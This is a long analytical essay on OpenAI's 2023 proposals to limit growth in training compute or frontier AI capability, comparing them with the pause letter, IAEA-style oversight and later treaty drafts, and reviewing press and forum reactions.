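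The threshold was hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not tell whether a planned training run would use more. If "more powerful" referred to capability instead, a developer could not be sure until it had trained the model.

The letter's supporters could reply that a crude rule is easier to check than a refined one. A passage in *AI #7*, a later issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter posted on LessWrong, makes this case for a pause combined with a cap on training runs, but concedes that it was far from obvious whether the cap would slow capabilities growth.

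The Institute argued that the time had come mainly because AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" without the planning that such systems needed. It cited OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 as part of its evidence for the first claim.

### How OpenAI replied

On 30 March, the Fortune journalist David Meyer noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) that the letter had drawn little reaction from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. The same day, Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) linked the letter to OpenAI's February statement, quoting Altman's remark about treating the risks as existential but not the sentence on compute.

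OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, published on 5 April 2023, says that the company spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training finished, and that later models might need longer. It asks policymakers and AI companies to ensure effective governance worldwide, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead", and supports regulation to make safety evaluations standard practice. It does not mention the letter or a limit on compute.

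OpenAI was defending its caution over releases, but the dispute was about whether to build the next model. The six months in OpenAI's account came between training a model and releasing it, whereas the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have come before training, as would the independent review in the sentence the Institute had quoted.

Brockman came closer to the subject the following week. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman on AI Safety, Critics Remain Skeptical* reported him saying that developers should have to report powerful training runs to governments and test their models for dangerous capabilities. He also supported governance of large-scale computing, with details that would change as the technology did. Reporting requirements would give governments the "insight" OpenAI had asked for in February. The magazine found his statement vague and said it offered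 nothing new.

Brockman also argued that a continuous series of slightly better systems is safer than occasional major upgrades. That argument fits a growth limit better than a pause, because developers under a limit would keep making small improvements, while those coming out of a pause might make a large one. He doesn't appear to have made this connection himself.

Altman addressed the letter on 13 April, by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Fox News reported that he "totally" agreed with the call for caution and more rigour on safety but did not think the letter was the best way to achieve it. An early version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, but Altman said it was not and would not be "for some time",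 according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, which raised safety issues that the letter had completely left out.

This was a reasonable criticism of a rule based on training runs. The Decoder thought he was probably referring to plugins, which gave GPT-4 access to the internet and other software. A plugin can make a model much more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without a new training run. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's suggestion to limit the compute used to create models.

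Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, answered more directly in an Associated Press interview published in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*. She agreed that some of the risks described in the letter were real but did not think signing a letter was an effective way to coordinate developers. She said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months and had already worked with other developers on basic safety standards for deployment. She did not say whether they had discussed training or compute.

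By OpenAI's account, it was going to do roughly what the letter asked, at least with GPT-5, but it had made no promise to anyone. The Institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers, and OpenAI offered neither. The Decoder pointed out that a Morgan Stanley analysis from February, based on Nvidia's chip sales, had concluded that GPT-5 was already in training. Outsiders had only the bank's inference and Altman's word to go on. Google was developing Gemini, and The Decoder expected Google to have the most powerful system by the end of the year.

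OpenAI may also have had reasons for waiting that had little to do with safety. Meyer (2023) reported that in April Altman said he thought the field was "at the end of the era" of giant models and would improve them in other ways. One reader of Mowshowitz's *AI #8* expected GPT-5 to need a hundred times GPT-4's training compute, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and concluded that such scaling was over for now. Even at the usual pace, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years. If OpenAI couldn't yet afford its next big training run, it gave up little by announcing that it had no plans to start one.

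Altman's remark about giant models may have referred only to the number of parameters. Developers can also use compute to train a model on more text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. If he meant that progress no longer depended on scale, the remark could have been an argument against a compute limit, because such a limit would then be less useful.

### Who decides, and by what sign

Altman's complaint about "where we need the pause" implies that a pause might be right somewhere, but he did not say where. Neither OpenAI in its April post nor Murati in her interview gave a condition that would make a limit on compute necessary. The Institute had at least named a date, but OpenAI could reject it without proposing another.

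OpenAI's wording left the decision to the developers, because a limit needs the "most advanced efforts" to agree. Any one of them can therefore block it by insisting that it is too early, and the developer most likely to do so is one that expects to gain from the next round of growth. The Institute rejected this arrangement and wrote that decisions about such powerful systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Bender had asked in February what entitled OpenAI to decide for humanity, but she also criticized the letter as "dripping with #AIHype".

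Some people also opposed giving the decision to governments. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote on Twitter that only governments could stop every team from scaling up language models, and that having them halt a technology they did not understand would be terrible policy. Daniel Castro, of an industry-funded think tank, warned that a pause would give China an advantage. Arati Prabhakar, the White House's science adviser, doubted that there was "a single plug" to pull. All three were responding to a proposed pause, but a growth limit would face the same difficulties for longer.

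The letter's signatories were not neutral judges either. Mowshowitz had reported at the start of March that Musk, who signed it, was looking to found a company to compete with OpenAI. A ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have kept OpenAI from advancing while its competitors caught up. Musk's interest doesn't make the letter wrong, but the commercial interests on both sides gave OpenAI and everyone else reason to distrust a deadline set by the other.

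They also disagreed about what the evidence showed. The Institute took GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people. Murati said in her interview that OpenAI was "far from the point of having a safe, reliable, aligned AGI system". That was a reason to wait if she meant that AGI itself was distant, but it supported the Institute's case if she meant that OpenAI did not yet know how to make such a system safe.

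An accident of the kind in Alexander's fire alarm argument might settle some of this, but it would do harm. A preset amount of compute would be a more practical sign, because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. The amount would be somewhat arbitrary, since no particular number of operations makes a model dangerous. But if developers chose it well in advance, they would know less about whom it would hurt, and none could later argue that they had not yet reached it.

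Alexander had asked for something similar three weeks before the date on the letter. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer "trigger-action plans" stating what would activate its commitments and what it would then do, so that it could not change the conditions later. He compared this to ExxonMobil making a legally binding promise to change its behaviour the moment warming passed 1.5 degrees. He was referring to the Charter's promise to assist a rival, but the sentence about compute needed such a plan even more. His essay included a reminder to himself, dated 1 March 2024, to check whether anything had come of the idea.

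## The May 2023 statement: a yearly limit on growth in capability

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, still gave no condition that would bring a limit into force, but it changed what the limit would apply to. In it, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* that they did not define superintelligence any more closely.

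In the February statement, Altman discussed superintelligence only in the section on the long term. He warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world", as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology. By May, he and his co-founders thought it was "a good time to start thinking" about how to govern superintelligence.

The May 2023 statement puts forward three ideas: coordination among the leading developers, an international authority, and research into how to make a superintelligence safe. It covers safety research in only two sentences, describing it as an open question on which OpenAI and others were working hard. The growth limit takes up half a sentence in the paragraph on coordination.

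### A joint project or a limit on growth

OpenAI wanted the leading developers to coordinate to keep superintelligence safe and help society absorb it. It gave two examples of how they might do this. Major governments could "set up a project that many current efforts become part of". Alternatively, "we could collectively agree" to limit "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier" to "a certain rate per year", backed by a new organisation.

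A joint project would end the race among its members by merging them, but OpenAI expected only "many" developers to join. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that similar plans for a single international laboratory depend on prohibiting such research everywhere else. Governments would then have to detect and stop unauthorised projects. The joint project would also have to decide how fast to advance.

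Under a growth limit, the companies would stay separate and keep competing. In February, OpenAI had left open whether each developer would measure growth from its own last model or from the best model anywhere. Its May wording, growth "at the frontier", suggests the best model anywhere. All developers would then face the same ceiling each year, so the leader could lose much of its head start, and developers would compete to reach the ceiling first.

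OpenAI did not explain why slower growth would be safer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out one possible mechanism in an economic model of AI restraint. The risk of catastrophe at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

where F is capability, Ḟ is the speed at which it grows, and S is the stock of knowledge from safety research. The term h(F) is the danger of having systems of a given capability in use, and k(F)Ḟ is the danger of moving to stronger systems that nobody yet understands. With slower growth, developers take each step when they know more about safety, but the world also spends more months with each generation of dangerous systems.

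Whether a limit reduces the total risk therefore depends on how quickly safety research progresses. With the numbers Gan assumes for illustration, a year of safety research cuts both dangers by nearly two thirds. If a year of research achieved almost nothing, slowing down could increase the total risk. OpenAI proposed a yearly limit, so developers would receive each year's allowance whether or not safety research had kept up.

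### What the authority could do

OpenAI thought the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Six days before the statement, Altman had suggested the same model to a US Senate subcommittee and recommended licences and tests for AI above "a threshold of capabilities", as AIwire (2023) reported.

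The new authority would oversee any developer above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and regulate how they secured it. OpenAI wanted it to focus on existential risk and leave other issues, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

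This list doesn't include the power to set or enforce a rate of growth, although OpenAI had just said that a new organisation would back the limit. The list ends with "etc.", so the founders may have taken that power for granted. But they did not explain who would choose the rate or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. They also did not mention a power to approve training runs in advance or stop one in progress.

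Restrictions on deployment come closest to limiting growth in capability. If a new model were too capable, the authority could keep it off the market until the limit rose. That would slow growth in the capability of models available to the public, but the developer would still have the new model and could use it in designing the next one.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the IAEA's inspections are based mainly on a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which makes them a legal obligation and names the agency as verifier. Similarly, a treaty could set the permitted growth in AI capability, and the authority OpenAI proposed could check that developers complied.

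Each year, developers above the threshold would declare their systems, and the authority would test them to find the frontier and calculate the next ceiling. Before a large training run, a developer would submit a forecast of the new model's capability. Inspectors would monitor the run, check compute and energy records for undeclared runs, and test the finished model.

Since such forecasts are unreliable, a developer could break the limit by accident, and the treaty would need a rule for this, perhaps requiring the developer to lock the model away. Tracking compute would give inspectors some warning of a large training run. They could estimate a data centre's size roughly from its energy use, but not tell whether its chips were training a new model or serving customers. Neither kind of tracking would expose a better training method. OpenAI claimed only that tracking "could go a long way"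 and give some hope of making the idea workable.

The comparison with the IAEA also raises doubts about the "backing power". Wasil points out that the agency inspects and reports but cannot punish anyone. After it found that Iran had broken the treaty, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, which led to a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew two years later. The equivalent body for chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in violation, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council prevented stricter measures. The United States and China also have vetoes there, so either could protect its own AI developers from penalties.

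Miles Brundage, one of the OpenAI staff whom the founders thanked in the post, later defended the idea in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, while acknowledging this weakness. He argues that the supply of computing hardware is much easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips and another, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. But he was writing while bombs were falling on Iran, even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country.

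OpenAI also left out the sharing of benefits, which helps make the IAEA attractive to its members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that the agency promotes nuclear research and shares the benefits, as well as setting standards and carrying out inspections. A country with no frontier developer of its own would have more reason to support inspections abroad if it received something in return.

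### Voluntary steps and the exemption

OpenAI suggested building up to the authority gradually. Companies could first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law.

This could work for audits, because a company can invite auditors in without slowing down. It is much less suitable for a growth limit. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that no AI company can slow the others, so the leading companies would have to adopt a limit together.

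A national law might have achieved this in 2023, when nearly all frontier companies were American or American-owned. The opportunity has narrowed since then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

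OpenAI also wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so GPT-4, then two months old, would have been exempt. Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, took this exemption as proof that Altman opposed regulation. OpenAI said that applying the same standards to much weaker technology would distract from the systems it was worried about.

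OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold. Several governments have since regulated models by training compute, with thresholds of around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A threshold of that size is about five times the estimated compute for GPT-4.

The exemption makes a growth limit harder to start applying, because if nobody audits models below the threshold, the authority can't reliably measure how fast they are improving. A developer could go from well below the threshold to far above it with one new model, and inspectors would audit it only afterward. To prevent this, even exempt developers would have to give notice of their largest training runs, which is roughly the "insight" OpenAI had wanted governments to have in February.

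### Would a growth limit need global surveillance?

Near the end of the post, the founders asked why anyone should build superintelligence, given the risks. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it was falling each year, and more and more groups were trying to build it. They wrote that stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

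OpenAI was right that a fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reach. Scher and colleagues estimated that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. The price of using a given level of AI has fallen faster. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that it was dropping about tenfold every 12 months, and Rediff (2025) reported a later OpenAI figure of 40-fold a year. But prices for users do not show what a model costs to build, and nobody knew how much compute superintelligence would need. The cost of training the leading models had been rising because developers added compute faster than better methods reduced the need for it.

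The shrinking amount of compute needed for a dangerous model is a serious problem for a permanent ban. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that as this amount falls, more groups can break an agreement and inspectors find it harder to locate hidden facilities. Both slowing and stopping need verification, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which treats them as mild and intense versions of the same restriction on training.

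But a ceiling that rises is easier to defend than one that stays still. Suppose, for simplicity, that effective compute is the measure of capability, that the agreement lets it grow by a factor g each year, and that better methods keep cutting the compute needed for any given capability threefold. If matching the ceiling takes C₀ operations at the start, then after t years it takes

$$C_t = C_0\left(\frac{g}{3}\right)^t$$

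| Permitted growth in effective compute | Physical compute needed to match the ceiling after five years |
|---|---|
| None (a halt) | 1/243 of the original amount |
| Twofold a year | about 1/8 |
| Threefold a year | the original amount |
| Fourfold a year | about 4 times the original amount |

Under a halt, a group with less than a hundredth of the leaders' original compute could break the agreement within five years. If effective compute were instead allowed to grow threefold a year, a cheat would still need as much physical compute as the largest training run used at the start. That would also be a strict limit, because effective compute had been growing roughly twelvefold a year. Frontier developers had been increasing physical compute about fourfold a year, and better methods added a threefold gain.

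The real advantage would be smaller, because chips keep improving and each year more groups can afford the same amount of compute. Progress in methods is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

Developers outside the agreement are another problem. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Let the participants' frontier advance at speed ν and the outsider's own research at speed a, while copying closes a share δ of the gap each month. If these stay constant, the gap moves towards

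$$G^* = \frac{\nu-a}{\delta}$$

As long as ν is at least as large as a, the outsider never overtakes the participants. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same date and level of capability. Participants could then slow down a great deal and stay ahead, although their lead would shrink. If the outsider were stronger, they would have to choose a higher limit or bring the outsider into the agreement.

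Detecting cheating by participants would require closer monitoring, especially because a capability limit covers better methods as well as larger training runs. The authority could catch some cheating by testing finished models, but only those it knew about. To find secret projects, it would probably have to monitor researchers as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) proposes interviews and whistleblower programmes for this purpose, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Monitoring this group would be intrusive, but far more limited than surveillance of everyone.

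Monitoring would also have to become faster over time. Gan considers a mutual pause in which a follower six months behind secretly resumes work. It would take 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it waited two years, because it would have far more computing power by then. A limit on capability growth would also let developers accumulate chips. The frontier would keep advancing, which would make catching up harder, but inspectors would still have less time to react as unused hardware built up.

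A moderate growth limit therefore avoids much of OpenAI's objection, mainly because it does not hold capability at one level forever. A tighter limit is closer to a halt and needs more surveillance. OpenAI did not specify a rate in its post, so it is unclear from the post how tight a limit it had in mind.

The objection would return if the rising ceiling approached a level people considered too dangerous to cross. They would have to stop there, and more efficient training methods would make the ban harder to enforce each year. Enforcement would be harder still if they stopped too late. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments must monitor their use as well as their training, including on small clusters of chips. A growth limit improves the situation only if people use the extra time to make superintelligence safe or to prepare ways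 to stop it.

### February and May compared

| | February statement | May statement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | growth in "compute used for creating new models" | growth in "AI capability at the frontier" |
| Time unit | none given | a year |
| Parties | "the most advanced efforts" | "we", apparently the leading developers |
| Trigger | "at some point" | none given for the limit; the authority would come "eventually" |
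| Enforcement | none mentioned | "backing power" of a new organisation, with no penalties specified |
| Strength of wording | a limit "may be important" | "we need some degree of coordination"; a limit is something "we could" agree |

OpenAI did not explain why it switched from limiting compute to limiting capability. In April, according to Meyer, Altman had said it was better to focus on "rapidly increasing capability" than on the number of parameters, but he was talking about building models, not limiting them. A capability limit would address his complaint that the open letter ignored what developers could build on top of GPT-4 without training a new model.

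By May, OpenAI had become firmer about coordination but less committed to any particular form of it. In February, Altman had specified only one kind of collective restraint, a compute limit. In May, the founders gave the growth limit as one of two examples and did not say which they preferred. They also dropped the related February suggestions of independent review before training and slowing down together "at critical junctures".

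Their position on audits also changed. In February, Altman had called for audits before each release. Three months later, he and his co-founders described audits as a burden that regulators should not impose on models below the threshold, which included every model OpenAI had released. The two positions are compatible if the February audits were voluntary, but OpenAI now wanted compulsory scrutiny to begin only with future models.

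The list of people thanked also changed. In February Altman had shown his draft to people at Anthropic and DeepMind, which would have been essential to any agreement. Of the six people thanked in May, five worked at OpenAI and the sixth, Helen Toner, sat on its board.

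## How the May statement was received

Most people who responded to the May statement in 2023 wrote about the proposed international agency. The growth limit drew less comment, and the closest discussion of it was on LessWrong and in a newsletter.

### The growth limit in the press

Four of eight news reports on the post mentioned the growth limit. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* listed "curbs on annual growth rates" as one form of coordination. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* covered it in half a sentence. The Decoder reported an agreement to limit how fast capabilities grow, but left out that the limit would be yearly. *AI Regulations Proposed By OpenAI Leaders* (2023), in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, misstated the limit, giving as an example a rule that companies work only on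 specific features in a given year. A company could follow that rule and still make its models far more capable.

The other four articles left out the proposed growth limit. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Google’s Sundar Pichai are now begging governments* (Prakash, 2023) reported that OpenAI had offered two alternatives, a joint government project and an agency, but in the post the alternative to the joint project was the growth limit. TechCrunch and International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* both quoted the founders on the need for coordination but omitted their examples of it. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating* concentrated on the agency. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's leaders claimed to support "tapping the brakes" but did not plan to do so yet, and it found the post "light on details and commitments".

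The proposed agency was easier to write about than the proposed limit. It was modelled on the well-known IAEA and had a list of powers, and Altman had already recommended it to the Senate, whereas the limit had no number attached. The agency also stayed in the news for longer. When OpenAI announced a research team on superintelligence in July, Capelouto (2023) noted in Semafor that the company had called for a body like the IAEA (*What experts make of OpenAI’s efforts to tackle ‘superintelligence’*). In late September, RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, published a commentary that discussed such calls.

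### Whether OpenAI meant it

Alberto Romero was one of the few commentators to assess the proposed limit directly. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), he called it "interesting", as long as it didn't apply to smaller efforts such as open-source projects. But he expected that any proposal requiring collective agreement would fail, because many people don't believe superintelligence is a threat or even possible.

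Romero also wondered how much OpenAI believed in slowing down, since it had rejected the six-month pause. In a TED talk in April, Brockman had used the overhang argument to defend releasing models in small steps. Romero accepted this argument and asked why it wouldn't count against a growth limit too. It does count against a limit, but less strongly than against a complete halt. OpenAI could therefore have opposed a pause and favoured slower growth without contradicting itself, although it never made that case.

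The same doubt came up on LessWrong, in *[Linkpost] “Governance of superintelligence” by OpenAI*. One commenter thought it "bonkers crazy" that OpenAI still seemed to believe it should make AI as capable as possible, as fast as possible. Another considered this unfair and quoted the yearly limit as evidence. The second commenter thought OpenAI was trying to balance safety against staying near the front of the race, where it thought it would have the most influence, and that the post described ways to make it safe for the company to slow down. The commenter also credited OpenAI with trying to get the public to talk about existential risk.

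A critic replied that OpenAI seemed unwilling to trade anything for its place at the front. If it wanted an international agency to limit growth, why had it not also promised to seek a similar arrangement with other laboratories in the meantime? The promise could have included an exception in case a rival was already training something more powerful than GPT-4. (The critic remembered the proposal as a limit on compute, which was the February version.)

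Someone answered that a for-profit company could hardly announce a limit on its own future business, and that competitors would overtake it if it did. Others argued over whether OpenAI's cap on investors' profits gave it more freedom. One thought the cap was so high that investors could sue if the company admitted to slowing down even a little. That is doubtful, since Altman had written in February that the governing nonprofit could override commercial interests. The point about competition was stronger, because although GPT-4 still had a clear lead, Google was already developing Gemini.

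But the critic had asked about a joint arrangement, and the danger of being overtaken is mainly an argument against slowing down alone. OpenAI could have offered to accept a limit only if certain rivals accepted it too, which would have left it free to carry on as before if they refused.

Some people outside the AI safety community favoured agreements among companies. Prakash reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wanted "an agreement among the key players" to avoid a race to the bottom, because he feared that premature government rules would be too restrictive. By contrast, TechCrunch quoted Timnit Gebru as saying that companies would not regulate themselves without external pressure. Neither was talking about OpenAI's growth limit, but they disagreed about whether developers would keep such a promise without a government to enforce it, and the limit depended on that.

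### The claim that stopping is too risky

Several people on LessWrong objected to OpenAI's claim that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. One complained that OpenAI had left out the reasoning.

Another commenter tried to explain why holding back might be dangerous. If developers held back, they might discover only five years later that language models could lead to AGI. With so much more compute available, they might reach AGI on the first attempt, after no public discussion and little safety work. The commenter also argued that language models might be easier to align than the alternatives, because systems built from them do some of their reasoning in ordinary language. If developers slowed work on language models, a more dangerous approach might overtake them, such as agents that learn by trial and error.

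The critic who had asked for the reasoning was unconvinced. The overhang argument assumes that some reckless developer will eventually use the spare compute, and OpenAI's work had made it easier for one to do so. Chipmakers were designing hardware for large models, and OpenAI's publications had given others hints about how to train them. A third participant called the choice between language models and agents false, since developers were already building agents out of language models. Faster progress on the models would make those agents more capable and leave less time to make them safe.

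The defender of OpenAI's reasoning conceded that humanity's chances would be much better if everyone went more slowly, and that adequate regulation, unlike one company stepping aside, would slow everyone. But the defender thought that controlling the pace of progress carefully enough to avoid an overhang would be even harder than alignment. In the defender's view, researchers had decent suggestions for aligning AI, but nobody had an equally promising way to get almost everyone to pass up such large opportunities.

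This is a serious objection to a growth limit, but it may exaggerate how many people would have to agree, because in 2023 a limit at the frontier would have applied mainly to a few companies.

Another reader was puzzled that OpenAI recommended coordination and an agency but then wrote as if only a global surveillance regime could stop superintelligence. Someone suggested that by "stopping" OpenAI meant stopping forever, rather than slowing, regulating or even pausing. This is probably right, since Altman had drawn the same distinction in February.

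### Complaints about euphemism

Members of the effective altruism movement, which has long funded and debated work on existential risk, also discussed the post online. One liked parts of it but found it emotionally hard to read, and asked why OpenAI used "euphemisms" such as the forecast that within ten years AI might do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This reader thought OpenAI actually expected something closer to thousands of years of scientific and economic progress in a short time, and that it might have feared nobody would take such a forecast seriously.

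An OpenAI employee who had given feedback on the post replied that they didn't much like the comparison with a corporation either, but denied that it was a euphemism. The employee argued that large corporations are very powerful, and that most people would find it crazy to suggest that computers could soon match them. They added that comparing your own product to nuclear weapons is an odd way to play it down. The first reader still doubted that the founders considered the corporate comparison a reasonable description of superintelligence, and felt that Altman had avoided the subject in the Senate too.

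A third participant, who had worked in corporate research for many years, thought the forecast was accurate. Once an AI can do one researcher's job, a company can copy it a hundred times, and the copies will work day and night and share everything they learn.

The disagreement matters for the growth limit, though the participants did not discuss it. If AI will be about as productive as a large company in ten years, governments may have time to set a limit and adjust it annually. If AI could compress centuries of research into a short period, annual adjustments might be too infrequent, and the limit would have to be in place before that period began.

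The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who described himself as on balance a fan of OpenAI, was unsure what to make of the post. He wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that he did not yet know whether he agreed with OpenAI's approach to superintelligence, and that he expected to find out over the next year or two.

### The agency and the nuclear comparison

Like OpenAI, Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic compared AI to nuclear weapons. Clark, who had reviewed the February statement, drew a parallel with the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 attempt to put atomic weapons under United Nations control. An essay published by the think tank CIRSD listed the AI ethics experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among the supporters of an IAEA for AI, and several nuclear specialists among its opponents.

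In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected mainly to the idea that inspectors could monitor AI as they monitor nuclear materials. Nuclear weapons require materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. AI is mostly software with many uses, and open-source models spread easily. Afina and Lewis acknowledged that training can require supercomputers, but did not consider whether inspectors could track those instead, as OpenAI had suggested.

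They preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits, risk assessments and a staged launch for each product. Like the restrictions on deployment in OpenAI's post, that would control what companies sell but not what they train.

The critics disagreed about how well the IAEA had worked. Afina and Lewis called its inspections "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s and North Korea as exceptions. Quartz saw little reassurance in the agency's record, noting that North Korea had expelled inspectors and left the agency, and that by 2019 budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections. Watson wrote in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed* that "we're already doomed" if the alarmists are right about AI and the world responds with an IAEA-style solution.

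Stewart (2023) argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states act together against a global threat only once they agree on what it is and that it is credible. They could see how nuclear weapons might destroy the world, but nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could. The same difficulty applies to the growth limit. Governments would have to agree on the danger and also on how far slowing growth would reduce it, or they would have no basis for choosing a rate.

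### Who would gain from the rules

Critics also suspected OpenAI of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve its own interests, often at competitors' expense. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) said that the large companies wanted to hold back open-source rivals. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* argued that OpenAI could protect its profits without constant, costly innovation if the government reduced the number of new competitors. Ravit Dotan, who led an AI ethics laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, said smaller companies worried that the rules would work only for bigger ones, according to International Business Times. These critics were mostly reacting to Altman's Senate testimony and its call for licences. Romero raised the same suspicion about the May statement itself, observing that superintelligence seemed to be the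 only reason to create a new agency, which OpenAI could then influence.

OpenAI's answer was the exemption for models below its capability threshold. This protects small companies and open-source projects that stay well behind the leaders, but does little for a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier. Quartz also found it unclear which models would qualify.

The charge fits licences better than it fits the growth limit. A licence imposes a cost on every entrant, which a large company can pay more easily. A common ceiling on capability would restrict the leader most. But it would also benefit the leader, because a newcomer with a much better method could catch up but not get far ahead, and the established companies could spend less on competing with each other. Much would depend on who set the rate of growth and chose the tests.

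Some LessWrong users were more worried about concentrated power than about growth. One wanted the joint government project to distribute its technology widely, so that AIs would check one another and no single AI or organisation could dominate. Another objected that safe systems would probably cost more and be less capable, in which case wide distribution would let unsafe systems outcompete them.

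### Present harms

Afina and Lewis also complained that hypothetical catastrophes were drawing public attention away from harm AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, though they thought such concerns deserved careful study as evidence came in. International Business Times reported that Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, worried that Altman's Senate proposals might slow progress on keeping the technology in check.

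The May statement briefly addresses current harms. "We must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too," the founders wrote, before adding that superintelligence would need special treatment. They wrote that society's likely approaches to existing systems "seem appropriate". A government can enforce privacy or discrimination law while it negotiates a limit on future models. But OpenAI proposed nothing new for current harms, and the post gave readers who considered existing protections inadequate little reason to change their minds.

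### From a growth limit to a fixed ceiling

Meanwhile, some researchers were designing international agreements far more specific than OpenAI's post. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture, sets out a draft treaty with numbers, definitions and a yearly review conference. The draft cites earlier work on international institutions, including a proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues for an organisation to oversee a moratorium on AI development using more than a certain amount of compute.

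Miotti also chose fixed thresholds over a permitted rate of growth. Under the proposed treaty, states would ban the development, use and possession of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate those above 10²¹. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about twenty times the compute at which the ban would start, so the treaty would have outlawed a model that OpenAI was already selling.

Both thresholds would fall over time to offset algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, states would have to lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years to keep permitted capability constant. Under OpenAI's suggestion, by contrast, permitted capability would rise every year. Miotti would allow the international agency to lift the ban only if it obtained "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence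 safely.

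## What a yearly limit would have measured: compute against capability

Unlike Miotti's treaty, OpenAI's two suggestions came without numbers, so the twofold yearly limit used below is only an illustration.

### A twofold limit on training compute

If the largest training run takes C₀ operations at the start, and an agreement lets it grow by a factor g each year, the ceiling after t years is

$$C(t) = C_0\, g^{\,t}$$

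OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before it made either suggestion, so GPT-4 is the natural starting point. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the probable hardware and training time, and labels the estimate low-precision. Without a limit, training compute might have kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, as it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's latest estimate for frontier language models is fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

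| After three years | Limit of 2× a year | Growth of 4.5× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of GPT-4's compute | 8 | 91 | 125 |
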